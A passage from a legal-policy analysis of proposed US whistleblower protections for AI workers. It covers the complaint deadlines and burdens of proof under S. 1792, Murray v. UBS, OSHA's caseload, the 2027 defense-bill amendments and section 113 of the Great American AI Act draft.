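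If OSHA finds for the worker, it issues a preliminary order reinstating her with back pay and damages. Either side then has 30 days to object and request a hearing before a Labor Department judge. An objection does not suspend reinstatement, so the company is supposed to take the worker back while it contests the finding. If nobody requests a hearing in time, the order becomes final and no court can review it. The department also treats an unchallenged dismissal as final, so a worker whose complaint is dismissed has to object even if she would rather go to court later.

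The losing side can ask the department's Administrative Review Board to review the judge's ruling. The department has 120 days from the end of the hearing to issue its final order. Either side then has 60 days to appeal to the federal court of appeals for the region where the retaliation happened or where the worker lived. The company must obey the order during the appeal unless the court suspends it.

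A worker who loses her case risks little money beyond her own legal bills. The Department of Labor can order her to pay up to $1,000 toward the employer's legal fees, but only if her complaint was frivolous or made in bad faith.

The table shows how the deadlines would apply to an engineer fired on 1 March 2027, assuming that everyone uses all the time allowed and that the hearing ends on 1 October.

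| Step | Time allowed | Date in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Complaint to the Labor Department | 90 days from the retaliation | 30 May 2027 |
| Findings and any preliminary order | 60 days from the complaint | 29 July 2027 |
| Objections and request for a hearing | 30 days from notice of the findings | 28 August 2027 |
| Right to sue if there is no final decision | 180 days from the complaint | 26 November 2027 |
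| Final order | 120 days from the end of the hearing | 29 January 2028 |
| Appeal | 60 days from the final order | 29 March 2028 |

A careful lawyer would not wait until 30 May, a Sunday on a holiday weekend. The department could meet every deadline and still miss the 180-day mark, because the three stages allow 210 days, not counting the hearing.

Courts may not be able to enforce a preliminary order to reinstate a worker. The department or the worker can sue to enforce an order "issued under paragraph (3)", which deals with final orders, but preliminary orders come under paragraph (2). A company could refuse to take the engineer back and argue that no court can force it to until the case is over. She could reply that keeping reinstatement in force during objections would be pointless if nobody could enforce it. Congress could settle the question by mentioning preliminary orders in S. 1792.

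### What each side has to prove

The worker must show that her disclosure was more likely than not a "contributing factor" in the employer's action against her, though it need not be the main reason. The employer can then avoid liability by proving, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have taken the same action without the disclosure. That standard is much higher than "more likely than not" but lower than the one for a criminal conviction.

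Suppose a company lays off 40 people, including a tester who had warned her manager that a model's safeguards were failing. Emails show that the manager added her name to the list after complaining about the warning. That would probably be enough to show that her warning was a contributing factor in her dismissal. The company could still win if it had chosen the 40 from a performance ranking completed before she gave the warning. If the ranking was only one of several things it considered, the company might show only that it would probably have dismissed her anyway, which would not be enough.

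The leading decision on these burdens is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Murray v. UBS Securities, LLC* (2024). Trevor Murray wrote research reports on commercial mortgage-backed securities for UBS, and federal rules required them to be independent. In December 2011 and January 2012, he told his supervisor that two leaders of the trading desk were pressing him to support their business strategies. The supervisor told him not to alienate the desk and later recommended removing him from his post, despite having recently given him a strong performance review. UBS fired Murray about a month after his second complaint.

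Murray sued under Sarbanes-Oxley and won, but an appeals court threw out the verdict because the trial judge had not told the jury that Murray had to prove "retaliatory intent". The Supreme Court unanimously reversed that ruling. It took retaliatory intent to mean something like animus, or ill will, and held that a whistleblower does not have to prove it. A whistleblower can use evidence of ill will to show that a disclosure contributed to a firing, but can also show this in other ways.

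UBS had argued that this would make employers liable for innocent decisions. The Court answered that the employer's defense prevents that, since an employer can avoid liability by showing that it would have treated the same way an otherwise identical employee who had made no report.

S. 1792 uses the same burdens of proof and closely follows the wording that the Court interpreted, so the ruling should apply to complaints under the bill. This would help whistleblowers at AI companies, where a manager might bear an engineer no ill will but decide that she has become difficult to work with since she raised a safety problem.

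### How much a disclosure has to contribute

Murray still lost his award on appeal. The trial judge had told jurors that a contributing factor was anything that "tended to affect in any way" the decision to fire him. In *Murray v. UBS Sec., LLC* (2025), a panel of the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit held 2–1 that this definition was too broad, because jurors might have asked whether whistleblowing tends to get people fired rather than whether it helped get Murray fired.

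The majority also considered "in any way" too broad. They gave the example of a company that consults its lawyers before firing a whistleblower. The disclosure has affected how the company handled the firing, even if it was not a reason for it.

The ruling threw out the $903,300 verdict and $1.77 million for Murray's legal bills, as Insurance Journal (2025) reported, and sent the case back to the trial judge. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case again on 24 November 2025, according to SCOTUSblog's *Murray v. UBS Securities, LLC* (2025). Murray still had no final judgment more than 13 years after losing his job.

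The result might have been different in another circuit. Murray had cited decisions from other appeals courts that used the broader definition, including one from the Ninth Circuit, which covers California. The Second Circuit replied that none of them had considered whether the phrase was suitable for a jury. In his later petition to the Supreme Court, *Murray v. UBS Securities, LLC* (2025), Murray counted eight appeals courts that had adopted the broader definition. An engineer in San Francisco might therefore have a slightly easier case than a colleague in New York.

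### Moving the case to a jury

A worker could take her complaint to court if the Labor Department had not decided it within 180 days, a right lawyers call the "kick-out". She would lose this right if her own bad faith had caused the delay. In court, she could demand internal documents and question the company's witnesses under oath, and either side could demand a jury. The bill's ban on forced arbitration is meant to preserve her access to court.

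If the Department of Labor misses its 180-day deadline, a worker who wants to sue in federal court would be wise to do so before the department rules against her. AIR21 bars other courts from reviewing a final order that a court of appeals could have reviewed. If the department rejected her claim on day 250 and she sued on day 260, she could point out that the department had missed the deadline, but the company would answer that she was asking a trial court to overturn the order.

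A more serious gap is that the bill does not expressly apply the AIR21 burdens of proof to lawsuits. The text Congress published applies them to "a complaint filed with the Secretary of Labor", and its clauses on lawsuits cover only the jury and the time limits. Sarbanes-Oxley expressly applies the AIR21 burdens to lawsuits as well.

An employer could therefore argue that ordinary rules apply in court, and that the worker must prove she would have kept her job if she had stayed silent. She could reply that the lawsuit continues the same claim, and that Congress would be unlikely to let workers leave a slow agency process for court if that made their cases harder to win. Her reading is more sensible, but adding one sentence to the bill would settle the question. Gitau and colleagues count the burden of proof among the bill's strengths and do not mention this omission.

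### Ninety days or six years

S. 1792 sets its own time limits for lawsuits, which are far longer than 90 days. A worker may not sue more than six years after the retaliation, or more than three years after she learned, or should have learned, the important facts. In any case, she may not sue more than ten years after the retaliation. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 has similar limits for people who report securities violations to the SEC, but they can sue without first filing a complaint with the Labor Department. S. 1792 requires that complaint and sets a short deadline for it.

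If the engineer in the example first consulted a lawyer in 2028, she probably could not succeed by filing a late complaint, waiting 180 days and then suing within the six years. The bill allows a lawsuit only after a complaint made "in accordance with" the AIR21 rules, which include the 90-day deadline. The longer limits would still let a worker who had complained on time wait for the department before deciding whether to sue.

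The short deadline is hardest on workers who don't know their employer has retaliated against them. For example, a company might quietly tell other laboratories not to hire a former researcher, who finds out two years later. The three-year rule seems designed for cases like hers, but AIR21's 90 days run from the date of the violation. The department's regulations for airline workers help somewhat, because they start the 90 days only once the employer has made its decision and communicated it to the worker. The researcher would need the department to apply the same approach to AI cases, including blacklisting that nobody announced.

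Congress could avoid the problem by following Sarbanes-Oxley, which uses the AIR21 procedure but allows 180 days to file a complaint, counted from the violation or from when the employee became aware of it. S. 1792 could adopt that wording, or a longer period, without changing anything else.

The time limits for filing a lawsuit are also unclear. Gitau and colleagues read them as six years from the retaliation or three years from its discovery, "whichever is later", up to a maximum of ten years, but the bill does not contain those words. Read literally, it bars a claim once either the six-year or the three-year limit has passed. An engineer who knew the facts on the day she was fired would have three years to sue on the literal reading and six on theirs.

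The ten-year limit supports Gitau and colleagues' interpretation, because the limit would have no purpose if every lawsuit had to begin within six years. Until a court or Congress settles the matter, the safe course is to file a complaint within 90 days and sue within three years.

### What a successful worker would receive

A worker who won would be entitled to:

- reinstatement, with the seniority she would have had;
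- twice her back pay, with interest;
- compensatory damages, including legal costs, expert witness fees and reasonable attorneys' fees;
- any other appropriate remedy.

If the engineer earned $300,000 a year and went 18 months without a salary, her back pay would be $450,000, which the bill would double to $900,000 before interest. Earnings from a new job would normally reduce the amount, but the bill does not specify whether to subtract them before or after doubling.

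Legal fees can matter as much as the award. A jury awarded Murray $653,300 in back pay and $250,000 for non-economic harm, according to the law firm Miller Nash, while his fees and costs came to almost twice that total. Few people could finance such a case themselves. A lawyer is more likely to take one if the company must pay the fees when the worker wins.

Reinstatement may help AI workers less than other workers. A company can restore a researcher's title and salary but still exclude her from important meetings. It may also be reluctant to give her access to its unreleased models if it accuses her of leaking.

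The largest uncertainty is how a court would treat equity. Vested shares already belong to the worker, and Gitau and colleagues think the bill probably lets her recover them. Her claim to shares that would have vested during the 18 months is less certain. She could claim them as back pay, which would be doubled, or as ordinary damages, which would not. A court could also reject the claim as speculative. Gitau and colleagues cite a recent decision, *Shah v. Skillz Inc.*, in which the court held that stock options are not wages. For an engineer who receives half her pay in shares, the court's treatment of equity could change the award by hundreds of thousands of dollars.

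### The Labor Department's caseload and record

OSHA received 14,125 whistleblower complaints in fiscal year 2025, according to its budget request for 2027. It opened 3,352 cases and completed 3,245. The average age of its pending investigations fell from more than 180 days to 151 after special teams worked through the oldest cases. That is about two and a half times the 60 days that AIR21 allows for an investigation, though it measures how long open cases had been waiting, not how long a typical case takes to finish.

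OSHA plans to complete 2,574 cases in 2026, about a fifth fewer than in 2025. Even if it meets its 2027 target of 185 days for the average age of pending investigations, many workers will gain the right to sue before OSHA has finished the first stage.

A separate subsection of AIR21 lets people ask a court to order officials to carry out their mandatory duties. S. 1792 borrows only subsection (b), so it does not include this option. The kick-out provision would therefore be the main remedy for delay.

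In May 2026, the most recent detailed results on OSHA's *Data and Statistics* page were from fiscal year 2023. The table below uses OSHA figures to compare that year's results under all the laws OSHA enforces with six years of results under Sarbanes-Oxley. Sarbanes-Oxley is the better guide to S. 1792 because it has a similar procedure and also covers many highly paid professionals.

| Outcome | All laws, 2023 | Sarbanes-Oxley, 2018–2023 |
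|---|---|---|
| OSHA found for the worker | 23 (0.6%) | 9 (1%) |
| Settled | 868 (24%) | 156 (19%) |
| Dismissed | 2,154 (59%) | 466 (58%) |
| Withdrawn | 562 (15%) | 83 (10%) |
| Moved to federal court | 42 (1%) | 89 (11%) |
| Total | 3,649 | 803 |

OSHA found for Sarbanes-Oxley workers nine times in six years, while ten times as many workers took their cases to court. Preliminary reinstatement, the most valuable part of the AIR21 procedure for someone who has just lost her income, therefore almost never happens. The low number of findings does not prove that OSHA is biased against workers, because employers have good reason to settle the strongest cases early, and some of the dismissed complaints will have been weak or outside the law.

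S. 1792 would probably not add many cases. Sarbanes-Oxley covers every company listed on a US stock exchange and produces only about 100 to 160 completed cases a year. But the cases could be difficult, because an investigator who usually deals with trucking or workplace injuries would have to judge whether an engineer could reasonably have believed that a model was dangerous.

OSHA's whistleblower program has also shrunk, from the equivalent of 145 full-time staff in 2023 to 114 in 2026. For 2027, the White House proposed that an expanded Office of Civil Rights within the Labor Department take over 24 of the 25 whistleblower laws that OSHA enforces. OSHA would keep 76 staff and handle only complaints under the Occupational Safety and Health Act, while the other 38 positions would move to the Office of Civil Rights. Complaints under S. 1792 would presumably go there too, since the bill assigns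 them to the Secretary of Labor without naming OSHA.

Richard Miller, a former labor policy director for House Democrats, predicted that the transferred cases "are going to rot", according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump's DOL Civil Rights Office Plan Sparks Efficiency Concerns* (2026). The division of staff seems roughly proportionate, since the 38 positions are a third of the total and the laws that would move account for about 30 percent of complaints. The law firm Conn Maciel Carey makes a similar comparison in *Proposed Changes to DOL's Administration of Whistleblower Protections*, but adds that its lawyers see investigators' caseloads continuing to rise.

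The new office would also have other duties, including handling discrimination complaints by the department's own employees. Many workers file complaints under several laws at once, and the department has not explained which office would investigate those complaints. Labor lawyers told Bloomberg Law that the Secretary could probably transfer the whistleblower cases without Congress's approval, although the budget as a whole faced strong opposition in Congress.

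### Proposals to cover equity

Gitau and colleagues want the bill to define back pay as including "equity or equity-like compensation", so that a worker would recover twice the value of the shares she lost. They argue that a remedy based on salary alone might cover only 20 to 30 percent of her loss and would do little to deter a large company. They compare a payout of $600,000 with the $6 billion a year that such a company might spend on stock compensation.

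The shares would be hard to value. A private company has no daily market price, and its value could triple or collapse between the firing and the judgment. A worker could receive far more than she would have earned by staying if the court used the later price and then doubled it, or far less if it used the earlier price. Congress could require the company to hand over the shares and double only the salary. That would put the worker where she would have been if she had stayed, without asking a jury to guess a price.

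### Fines and criminal charges

S. 1792 includes no fines for retaliation. A company that retaliates pays only what it owes the worker and its own legal fees. In airline cases under AIR21, the Federal Aviation Administration has been able since 2024 to fine a company that ignores a final order, but no agency has that role for AI.

Gitau and colleagues propose letting the Secretary of Labor fine individuals up to $10,000 and organizations up to 1 percent of their worldwide annual revenue for each violation. A company with revenue of $5 billion could be fined $50 million, more than 50 times the engineer's doubled back pay. Senior executives would notice a fine that large, while they may never hear about an ordinary employment claim.

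A fine based on revenue could also be badly out of proportion to the violation. The bill covers any employer, so a hospital group with the same revenue as a large AI developer would risk the same fine if one department head demoted a nurse for complaining about a diagnostic tool. Larger fines might push companies to settle early, or make them fight every case to avoid a finding against them. The Supreme Court ruled in 2024 that the SEC could not impose fines for securities fraud through its own judges, because the accused had a right to a jury. A company would surely cite that ruling to challenge fines imposed by the Labor Department. A fine with a fixed maximum, imposed by a court and only on large AI developers, would avoid most of these problems.

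The proposed criminal penalties apply to individuals. A manager who knowingly and willfully retaliated could go to prison for up to a year. The maximum would rise to five years if the manager used or threatened violence, or if the worker had reported a substantial and specific danger. Federal law already allows up to ten years in prison for retaliating against someone who gives a law enforcement officer truthful information about a federal crime, but it does not cover reports of dangers that are legal, or reports to Congress.

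Gitau and colleagues expect few prosecutions and hope the threat alone will deter managers, who currently know that the company will pay. But the longer sentence would apply to one of the main kinds of report the bill protects, so a manager who fired a safety researcher could face the same maximum as one who threatened her with violence. Criminal charges could also make the worker's own case harder, because a manager who risks prison has a strong reason to refuse to testify and is often the only person who knows why the company fired her.

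### Relief while the case continues

Another proposal would let a court protect the worker's job during the case, once there was reasonable cause to believe her employer had retaliated. Gitau and colleagues take the idea from California law and also cite the federal Mine Act. They do not discuss the preliminary reinstatement that AIR21 already provides on the same finding.

A court order would still offer stronger protection, because a company that defied it would be in contempt, whereas the company might face no consequences for ignoring a preliminary order from the Labor Department. However, the proposal would help very few workers if they had to wait for OSHA to find reasonable cause. They would gain much more if they could ask a judge for temporary protection soon after filing a complaint.

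AI companies could reasonably object to taking back someone they suspected of stealing secrets. The judge could order the company to keep paying her and let her shares keep vesting, without restoring her access to its systems. That would protect her income and cost the company little if she later won, though the company might never recover the money if she lost.

### A presumption of retaliation within 90 days

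Gitau and colleagues would also copy a California rule under which a court presumes retaliation if the employer acts against a worker within 90 days of a protected disclosure. The employer could rebut the presumption with evidence. UBS fired Murray about a month after his second report, so this rule would have given him the presumption at the start of his case. Timing already helps workers show that a disclosure was a contributing factor in the employer's action, but an investigator or jury may not find it sufficient.

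The 90-day rule would have an unusual effect at AI companies, where some employees' job is to look for dangerous flaws and their reports to a supervisor count as protected disclosures. A safety tester might make a protected disclosure every few weeks, so almost any decision to discipline or dismiss her would fall within 90 days of one and be presumed retaliatory. An employee who expected to lose her job for poor work could also file a report to gain the presumption.

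Employers could still defend themselves, but they already have to meet the clear and convincing standard once a worker has shown that her disclosure contributed to the action against her. Congress could limit the presumption to reports made outside the company, which are rarer and more likely to provoke retaliation. A safety tester who had told only her manager would then have to prove that her report contributed, as she would under the current bill.

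## The attempt to attach the protections to the 2027 defense bill

By 24 June 2026, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act (S. 1792) had been in the Senate health committee for 13 months. That day, Grassley and Coons tried another route, submitting Senate Amendment 6115 to S. 4784, the Senate's version of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2027. Sayidali and colleagues describe the amendment's protections as nearly identical to those of S. 1792. On 13 July the two senators submitted another amendment, number 6604. Its definitions follow S. 1792 so closely that it is almost certainly a second version of the same proposal.

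### Why sponsors use the defense bill

Congress has passed a defense authorization act every year for more than six decades, and the act often carries proposals that have little to do with the armed forces. The final text of the 2026 act included survivor benefits for the families of firefighters who die of job-related cancers, according to Ripon Advance's *Several Nunn-backed provisions secured in final NDAA* (2025). Those benefits began as a stand-alone bill with 175 House cosponsors. The AI whistleblower bill, with seven House cosponsors, had more reason to take the same route.

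Using the defense bill would also bypass the health committee, because an amendment on the Senate floor does not need that committee's approval. But the leaders of the Armed Services Committee usually consult the chairs of other committees before accepting provisions on their subjects, so an unwilling health committee chair could still hinder the amendment.

Other members were also using the bill for AI policy. Senators Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, and Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, proposed letting AI companies share information about severe security risks, and agree to delay a model's release, without breaking antitrust law. The risks they listed include AI that helps build weapons of mass destruction and the theft of AI by hostile countries. That proposal fits fairly naturally in a defense bill. The whistleblower proposal covers national security dangers too, but S. 1792 would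 also protect a nurse who complains about a hospital's diagnostic software, and the Labor Department would enforce it.

Senate rules normally allow amendments on almost any subject, but once 60 senators vote to close debate on a bill, only amendments germane to it are in order. An employment law for the whole AI industry might well not be germane to a defense bill. Its sponsors would then need their colleagues' consent, or a place in a package that the committee's leaders had already accepted.

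Using the defense bill also has drawbacks. A single provision gets little attention in a bill of well over a thousand pages, and the AI proposal could become law without a hearing. S. 1792 has drafting problems that a committee could easily fix, such as its failure to expressly apply the AIR21 burdens of proof to lawsuits. If negotiators copied the text unchanged, whistleblowers might have to wait years for a court or another Congress to fix it, as federal employees once did. Others can also try to add provisions to the defense bill, including opponents of state AI laws, who tried to use it in 2025.

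### What it means to submit an amendment

Submitting an amendment is easy and commits the Senate to nothing. The Congressional Record (2026) for 24 June lists 541 new amendments, numbered 6020 to 6560, most or all of them to the defense bill. Senators submitted another 108 on 13 July. Each entry describes an amendment "intended to be proposed", which the Senate has ordered to "lie on the table". The phrase sounds like a rejection, but it means only that the text is printed and available. (A motion "to table" an amendment under debate, by contrast, kills it.)

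The amendment can advance only after the Senate takes up the bill. A senator can then call up the amendment, which puts it formally before the chamber, and the Senate can debate it and vote. If a majority agrees, the amendment becomes part of the Senate's bill. Because hundreds of amendments are waiting, party leaders usually negotiate a short list that will get separate votes.

Most successful amendments never appear on that list. The chair of the Armed Services Committee and the senior member from the other party collect proposals that nobody strongly opposes into a "managers' package", which the Senate adopts as a whole. This would probably be the best route for Grassley and Coons, since their proposal has sponsors from both parties and would cost the government little. But the Senate usually adopts these packages by unanimous consent, so a single senator could keep the proposal out by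 objecting.

The Congressional Record shows only that amendments 6115 and 6604 were submitted, which is the first step for an amendment. Even an adopted amendment has to survive negotiations with the House.

### Whether the amendment adds contractors

The original bill, S. 1792, already names current and former independent contractors, as the summary site PolicyRisk also notes. A freelancer whom a developer pays to attack its models, for example, would be protected under either the original or the defense bill version. Sayidali and colleagues write that the defense bill version strengthens the original by extending protection "to contractors as well as employees", which is misleading.

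In Amendment 6604, however, as printed in the Congressional Record (2026) for 13 July, a covered individual can also be a contractor (without the word "independent"), a subcontractor, a personal services contractor, a grantee, a subgrantee or an agent. Most of these words appear in section 4712, but that law protects employees of federal contractors and grant recipients, while the amendment lists the contractors and grantees themselves.

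The definition of an employer still depends on pay, as it does in S. 1792, so the longer list helps some people much more than others.

Grantees may gain the most. Suppose an AI developer gives a professor a grant to test whether its models deceive their users. She finds a serious danger, tells a Senate committee, and loses the grant. Under S. 1792 she would have to argue that she was the developer's independent contractor. Under the July text she is a grantee, and if the grant paid for specified tests, the developer looks like an employer that paid her for work. Her claim would be weaker if the money was a gift for research she chose herself. It would also be weaker if the developer paid her university, as is common, because the university would then be the grantee.

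The protection for subcontractors is less clear. A developer might hire a testing firm, which then hires a freelancer. S. 1792 already protects the freelancer against the testing firm, because she is its independent contractor. Adding the word "subcontractor" achieves very little unless it also protects her against the developer, and courts tend to avoid readings that make a word redundant. Her lawyer could therefore argue that the developer may not order the firm to drop her. The developer would reply that it never paid her, and that the drafters had simply copied a familiar list from contracting law. Her argument is stronger than it would be under S. 1792, but changing the definition of an employer would be safer.

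The amendment does the least for people who test models without pay. Sayidali and colleagues write that a company can cut off invited testers by suspending their accounts or invoking its terms of service, and that independent researchers also risk being sued. They acknowledge that breaking those terms can be a fair reason to end someone's access, but worry that a company could use the same rules against a researcher who finds something inconvenient. They count this among the gaps that the defense bill version shares with the original. The July definitions support this, because an unpaid academic is not a grantee and a login alone is not payment for her work.

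An "agent" is someone authorized to act for another, such as an outside lawyer or a recruiter. The term could cover a consultant who negotiates for a developer and learns that the developer is misleading a regulator. A lawyer would still owe clients a duty of confidentiality.

### Reportable matters, recipients and remedies

Sayidali and colleagues write that the defense bill version keeps the most important feature of S. 1792, protection for reports of a substantial and specific danger that breaks no law. They say it also includes the reasonable belief standard.

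The July text, Amendment 6604, may differ from S. 1792 on security lapses. S. 1792 has eight definitions, including one of "emerging artificial intelligence technology", which limits reportable security vulnerabilities to those that expose state-of-the-art systems. Amendment 6604 has six definitions in alphabetical order, with none between "covered individual" and "employer", where that term would appear. If the sponsors dropped the limit, an engineer could report a weakness that exposed an older but still dangerous model. They may instead have moved the limit into another definition, so the missing entry alone does not prove that more reports would qualify.

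Both versions protect reports made inside the company and to outside authorities. Grassley deliberately left reports to the press or the public out of the original, and nothing in the July definitions or in Sayidali and colleagues' account suggests that the sponsors added them.

Sayidali and colleagues say less about enforcement. They mention "meaningful remedies against retaliation" and a ban on arbitration agreements made before a dispute, but not the 90-day deadline for complaints, the option to go to court after 180 days without a decision, or double back pay. Their description of the arbitration ban fits the Sarbanes-Oxley Act better than S. 1792, which bans agreements that require arbitration "prior to seeking relief". They may just be using the usual shorthand for such bans, but if the amendment does use the Sarbanes-Oxley wording, employers would lose one argument they could make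 for keeping a worker out of court.

The sponsors did not add a penalty for agreements that appear to forbid reporting or an express ban on taking back a worker's equity.

### What happened to the amendment

The defense bill moved more slowly in the Senate than in the House. The House passed its version, H.R. 8800, by 216 votes to 212 on 22 July, according to the watchdog group POGO (2026). The Senate voted 50–46 to bring its version, S. 4784, to the floor, but the attempt failed because it fell short of the 60 votes normally needed. The year before, the Senate had passed its defense bill 77–20.

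Senators could not call up amendments to the bill because it was not on the floor. Amendments 6115 and 6604 therefore did not get a vote in the summer of 2026, and neither did hundreds of others. The lack of a vote is not evidence of how much support the two amendments had.

POGO reported on 18 September that Congress was about to begin reconciling the two versions. The Senate could still debate its bill first, or it could go into the negotiations with the text its Armed Services Committee had written. Going in with the committee's text would be bad for Grassley and Coons, because it did not include their amendments.

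The final defense bill can include the protections even if neither chamber has adopted them, provided party leaders and the relevant committees agree. In several recent years the Senate never finished its own defense bill, and the leaders of the two Armed Services Committees settled the final text informally. In that process, a handful of people negotiate in private and can drop a provision without anyone having to vote against it.

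A matching provision in H.R. 8800 would have made the proposal much harder to drop, because the House negotiators would have had a reason to defend it. Sayidali and colleagues, writing four weeks after the House vote, mention only the Senate amendment. It remains unconfirmed whether the House bill has a counterpart, what the negotiators did after September, and whether any final text includes the AI protections. The protections were not law in early December 2026.

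If the defense act passes without the protections, the sponsors will have very little time left to pass them. The amendments lapse when the 119th Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and the next defense bill will not reach the Senate floor until well into that year.

### The separate bill on federal contractors

The amendment is easy to confuse with the Expanding Whistleblower Protections for Contractors Act, which was moving through Congress at the same time and was on the House floor schedule for 30 November 2026. Grassley is a sponsor of both, and both concern "contractors". In the AI amendment, the word means someone who works for any covered employer, public or private, while in the other bill it means those that work for the federal government.

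Senator Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, introduced the contractors bill, *S. 874* (U.S. Senate, 2025), with Grassley on 5 March 2025. Its stated purpose is to protect whistleblowers "when a Federal employee orders a reprisal". The Senate's homeland security committee approved a rewritten version that December, and the full Senate later took it up by unanimous consent (Congressional Record).

S. 874 targets orders from federal officials to remove contractor employees who report problems. Section 4712 may leave such an employee without a remedy if the company had no choice but to obey the order. For example, an engineer at an AI company with a Pentagon contract might tell an inspector general that the company's targeting software fails in bad weather, and a Pentagon official might then tell the company to remove her.

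It would not help an engineer whose company has no federal contract or grant, however dangerous the company's models are, even though the AI amendment was written for people like her. An engineer at a Pentagon supplier could benefit from both but would have to track two procedures. Section 4712 gives her three years to complain to an inspector general, while S. 1792 would give her 90 days to complain to the Labor Department.

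## The Great American AI Act draft and the FRONTIER Act

On 4 June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. The proposal is much broader than the defense bill amendment that Grassley and Coons submitted three weeks later, but it includes similar whistleblower protections. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), the draft borrows from several earlier bipartisan bills, including on whistleblower protection. Obernolte was already the sponsor of the House version of the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, according to the U.S. Congress text of that bill, H.R. 3460.

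The draft protects fewer reports than that bill does. In July, Obernolte and Trahan turned part of the draft into a formal bill, the FRONTIER Act, but left out whistleblower protection.

### New duties for AI developers

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) deals first with catastrophic risk, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. Developers that build the largest models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to publish and follow a safety framework. These developers, and smaller ones with revenue down to $50 million, would have 15 days to tell the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, about a "critical safety incident", such as the theft of a model's weights or a loss of control over the model. If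 an incident posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer would have to tell a law enforcement agency within 24 hours. The developers above $500 million would also have to hire auditors licensed by CAISI to check whether their frameworks are adequate and whether they follow them. Violations could cost up to $1 million a day. These duties would expire three years after the draft became law.

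### What section 113 copies

Section 113 of the draft contains the whistleblower protections, and most of it follows S. 1792 closely. The workers it covers, the people who may receive their reports, the complaint procedure, the remedies and the waiver ban are essentially the same.

The draft also repeats some of the flaws in S. 1792. It does not expressly apply the AIR21 burdens of proof to lawsuits, and it has the same confusing combination of three-year, six-year and ten-year time limits.

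S. 1792 excludes common commercial products with embedded AI from its definition of an AI system. Section 113 drops that exclusion, a small change that helps workers. For example, an employee who reported that a navigation app's AI was breaking federal law would not have to argue about whether the app counted as an AI system.

### What section 113 leaves out

Section 113 drops S. 1792's category of AI security vulnerabilities. It also defines an AI violation as a breach of federal law or related regulations, which leaves out that bill's protection for reports of neglected dangers.

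Section 113 also covers a narrower range of federal law breaches than S. 1792. S. 1792 covers breaches "related to or committed during" the development, deployment or use of AI, while section 113 covers only those "related to" it. S. 1792 arguably covers unpaid overtime for people who label training data, but such a claim would be much harder to bring within section 113.

Section 113's lack of a security category matters most before a theft. Under S. 1792, an engineer who found that former contractors could still log in to the server holding her company's newest model could report this immediately. Under section 113, she would need to identify a breach of federal law, and there might be none until somebody stole the model.

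A tester would face a similar problem if she found that a new model gives workable advice on attacking a water system and her company planned to release it anyway. S. 1792 would protect her report to a federal agency. Section 113 would clearly protect it only if she reasonably believed that the release, or something connected with it, broke federal law.

The sponsors describe section 113 even more narrowly. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* describes it as protecting people who report "a violation of federal AI law". That phrase would seem to exclude securities fraud, even when a company commits it by lying to investors about a model. The draft's wording would cover that fraud, and courts apply a statute's wording over a summary. An employer could still quote the summary to argue for a narrower reading.

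### How much the section would add to state law

In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) calls the lack of effective whistleblower protection a "serious defect" in a draft that he otherwise considers the best federal framework for frontier AI so far. He points out that state laws already protect employees who report lawbreaking, including in California, where most of the relevant employees live. A federal law that protects the same reports would therefore add little. Those employees lack protection for reporting serious risks from legal activity, and S. 1792 would provide it.

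This criticism of which reports the draft covers is fair, but section 113 would add more on remedies. An engineer who has signed an arbitration agreement may have to take her California claim to a private arbitrator, because the Federal Arbitration Act generally stops states from banning such agreements. Congress can make exceptions to its own law, and section 113 would make one that lets the engineer put her federal claim before a jury. It would also give a claim to independent contractors, whom many employment laws leave out, and to employees in states with weak whistleblower laws.

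Bullock accepts that a flawed whistleblower provision is at least slightly better than none. Sayidali and colleagues call S. 1792 the strongest proposal and describe the draft as a substantial step forward only "to an extent".

### Does a cross-reference cover dangers after all?

Section 113 protects reports of federal violations and "any other lawful disclosure or protected conduct" under paragraphs (8) and (9) of section 2302(b) of title 5 of the U.S. Code. Bullock takes the section to protect only reports of federal violations, but the quoted phrase could widen it considerably.

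Those paragraphs protect federal employees. Paragraph (8) lists the disclosures that the Whistleblower Protection Act covers, including disclosures of lawbreaking and of substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety. Paragraph (9) covers actions such as filing a grievance, cooperating with an inspector general and refusing an order that would require breaking the law.

On a broad reading, the cross-reference describes the kinds of disclosure that section 113 protects, whoever makes them. An AI engineer who reports a substantial and specific danger would then be protected even if nobody had broken the law. The word "other" supports this reading because it suggests the drafters wanted to protect something besides reports of AI violations.

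This would go further than S. 1792 in one respect, because paragraph (8) requires the worker to report only a danger, while S. 1792 requires a report of an inadequate response to one. A tester who was fired the same day she warned her manager would have a good claim, even though the company had had no time to respond. The broad reading might also protect an engineer who refused to falsify a report to CAISI, since section 113 separately mentions carrying out protected conduct "with respect to" a supervisor. But paragraph (8) does not mention dangers to national security, which S. 1792 covers.

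On the narrow reading, an engineer at a private company cannot make a disclosure "under" the two paragraphs, because they protect federal employees and applicants for federal jobs. The cross-reference would then matter only in unusual cases, such as when a former civil servant's new employer punishes her for something she disclosed while in government.

The narrow reading gives the cross-reference almost no effect, while the broad reading makes the definition of an AI violation nearly redundant, because paragraph (8) already covers violations of any law. The broad reading would also extend far beyond AI. Section 113 applies to almost every private employer, so a hotel cleaner who reported a blocked fire exit could sue under an AI law. Courts are reluctant to infer so large a change from a cross-reference. A judge could limit the phrase to disclosures about AI, as the section's title suggests,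 but the text does not state that limit.

The narrow reading seems more likely to prevail. The summary from Trahan's office mentions only violations of law. Bullock also reports that the office signaled it might be willing to fix the gap he identified. It would have had less reason to do so if it thought the draft already covered dangers. A fired engineer's lawyer should argue for the broad reading, but an engineer deciding whether to report would be unwise to rely on it. Congress could settle this by adding dangers to the definition of an AI violation, as S. 1792 does.

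### How new duties would create new violations

Bullock's comparison with existing state law also understates how much the draft would change what counts as a violation. The draft would create several federal duties specifically for AI developers, and employees could report a breach of any of them as an AI violation.

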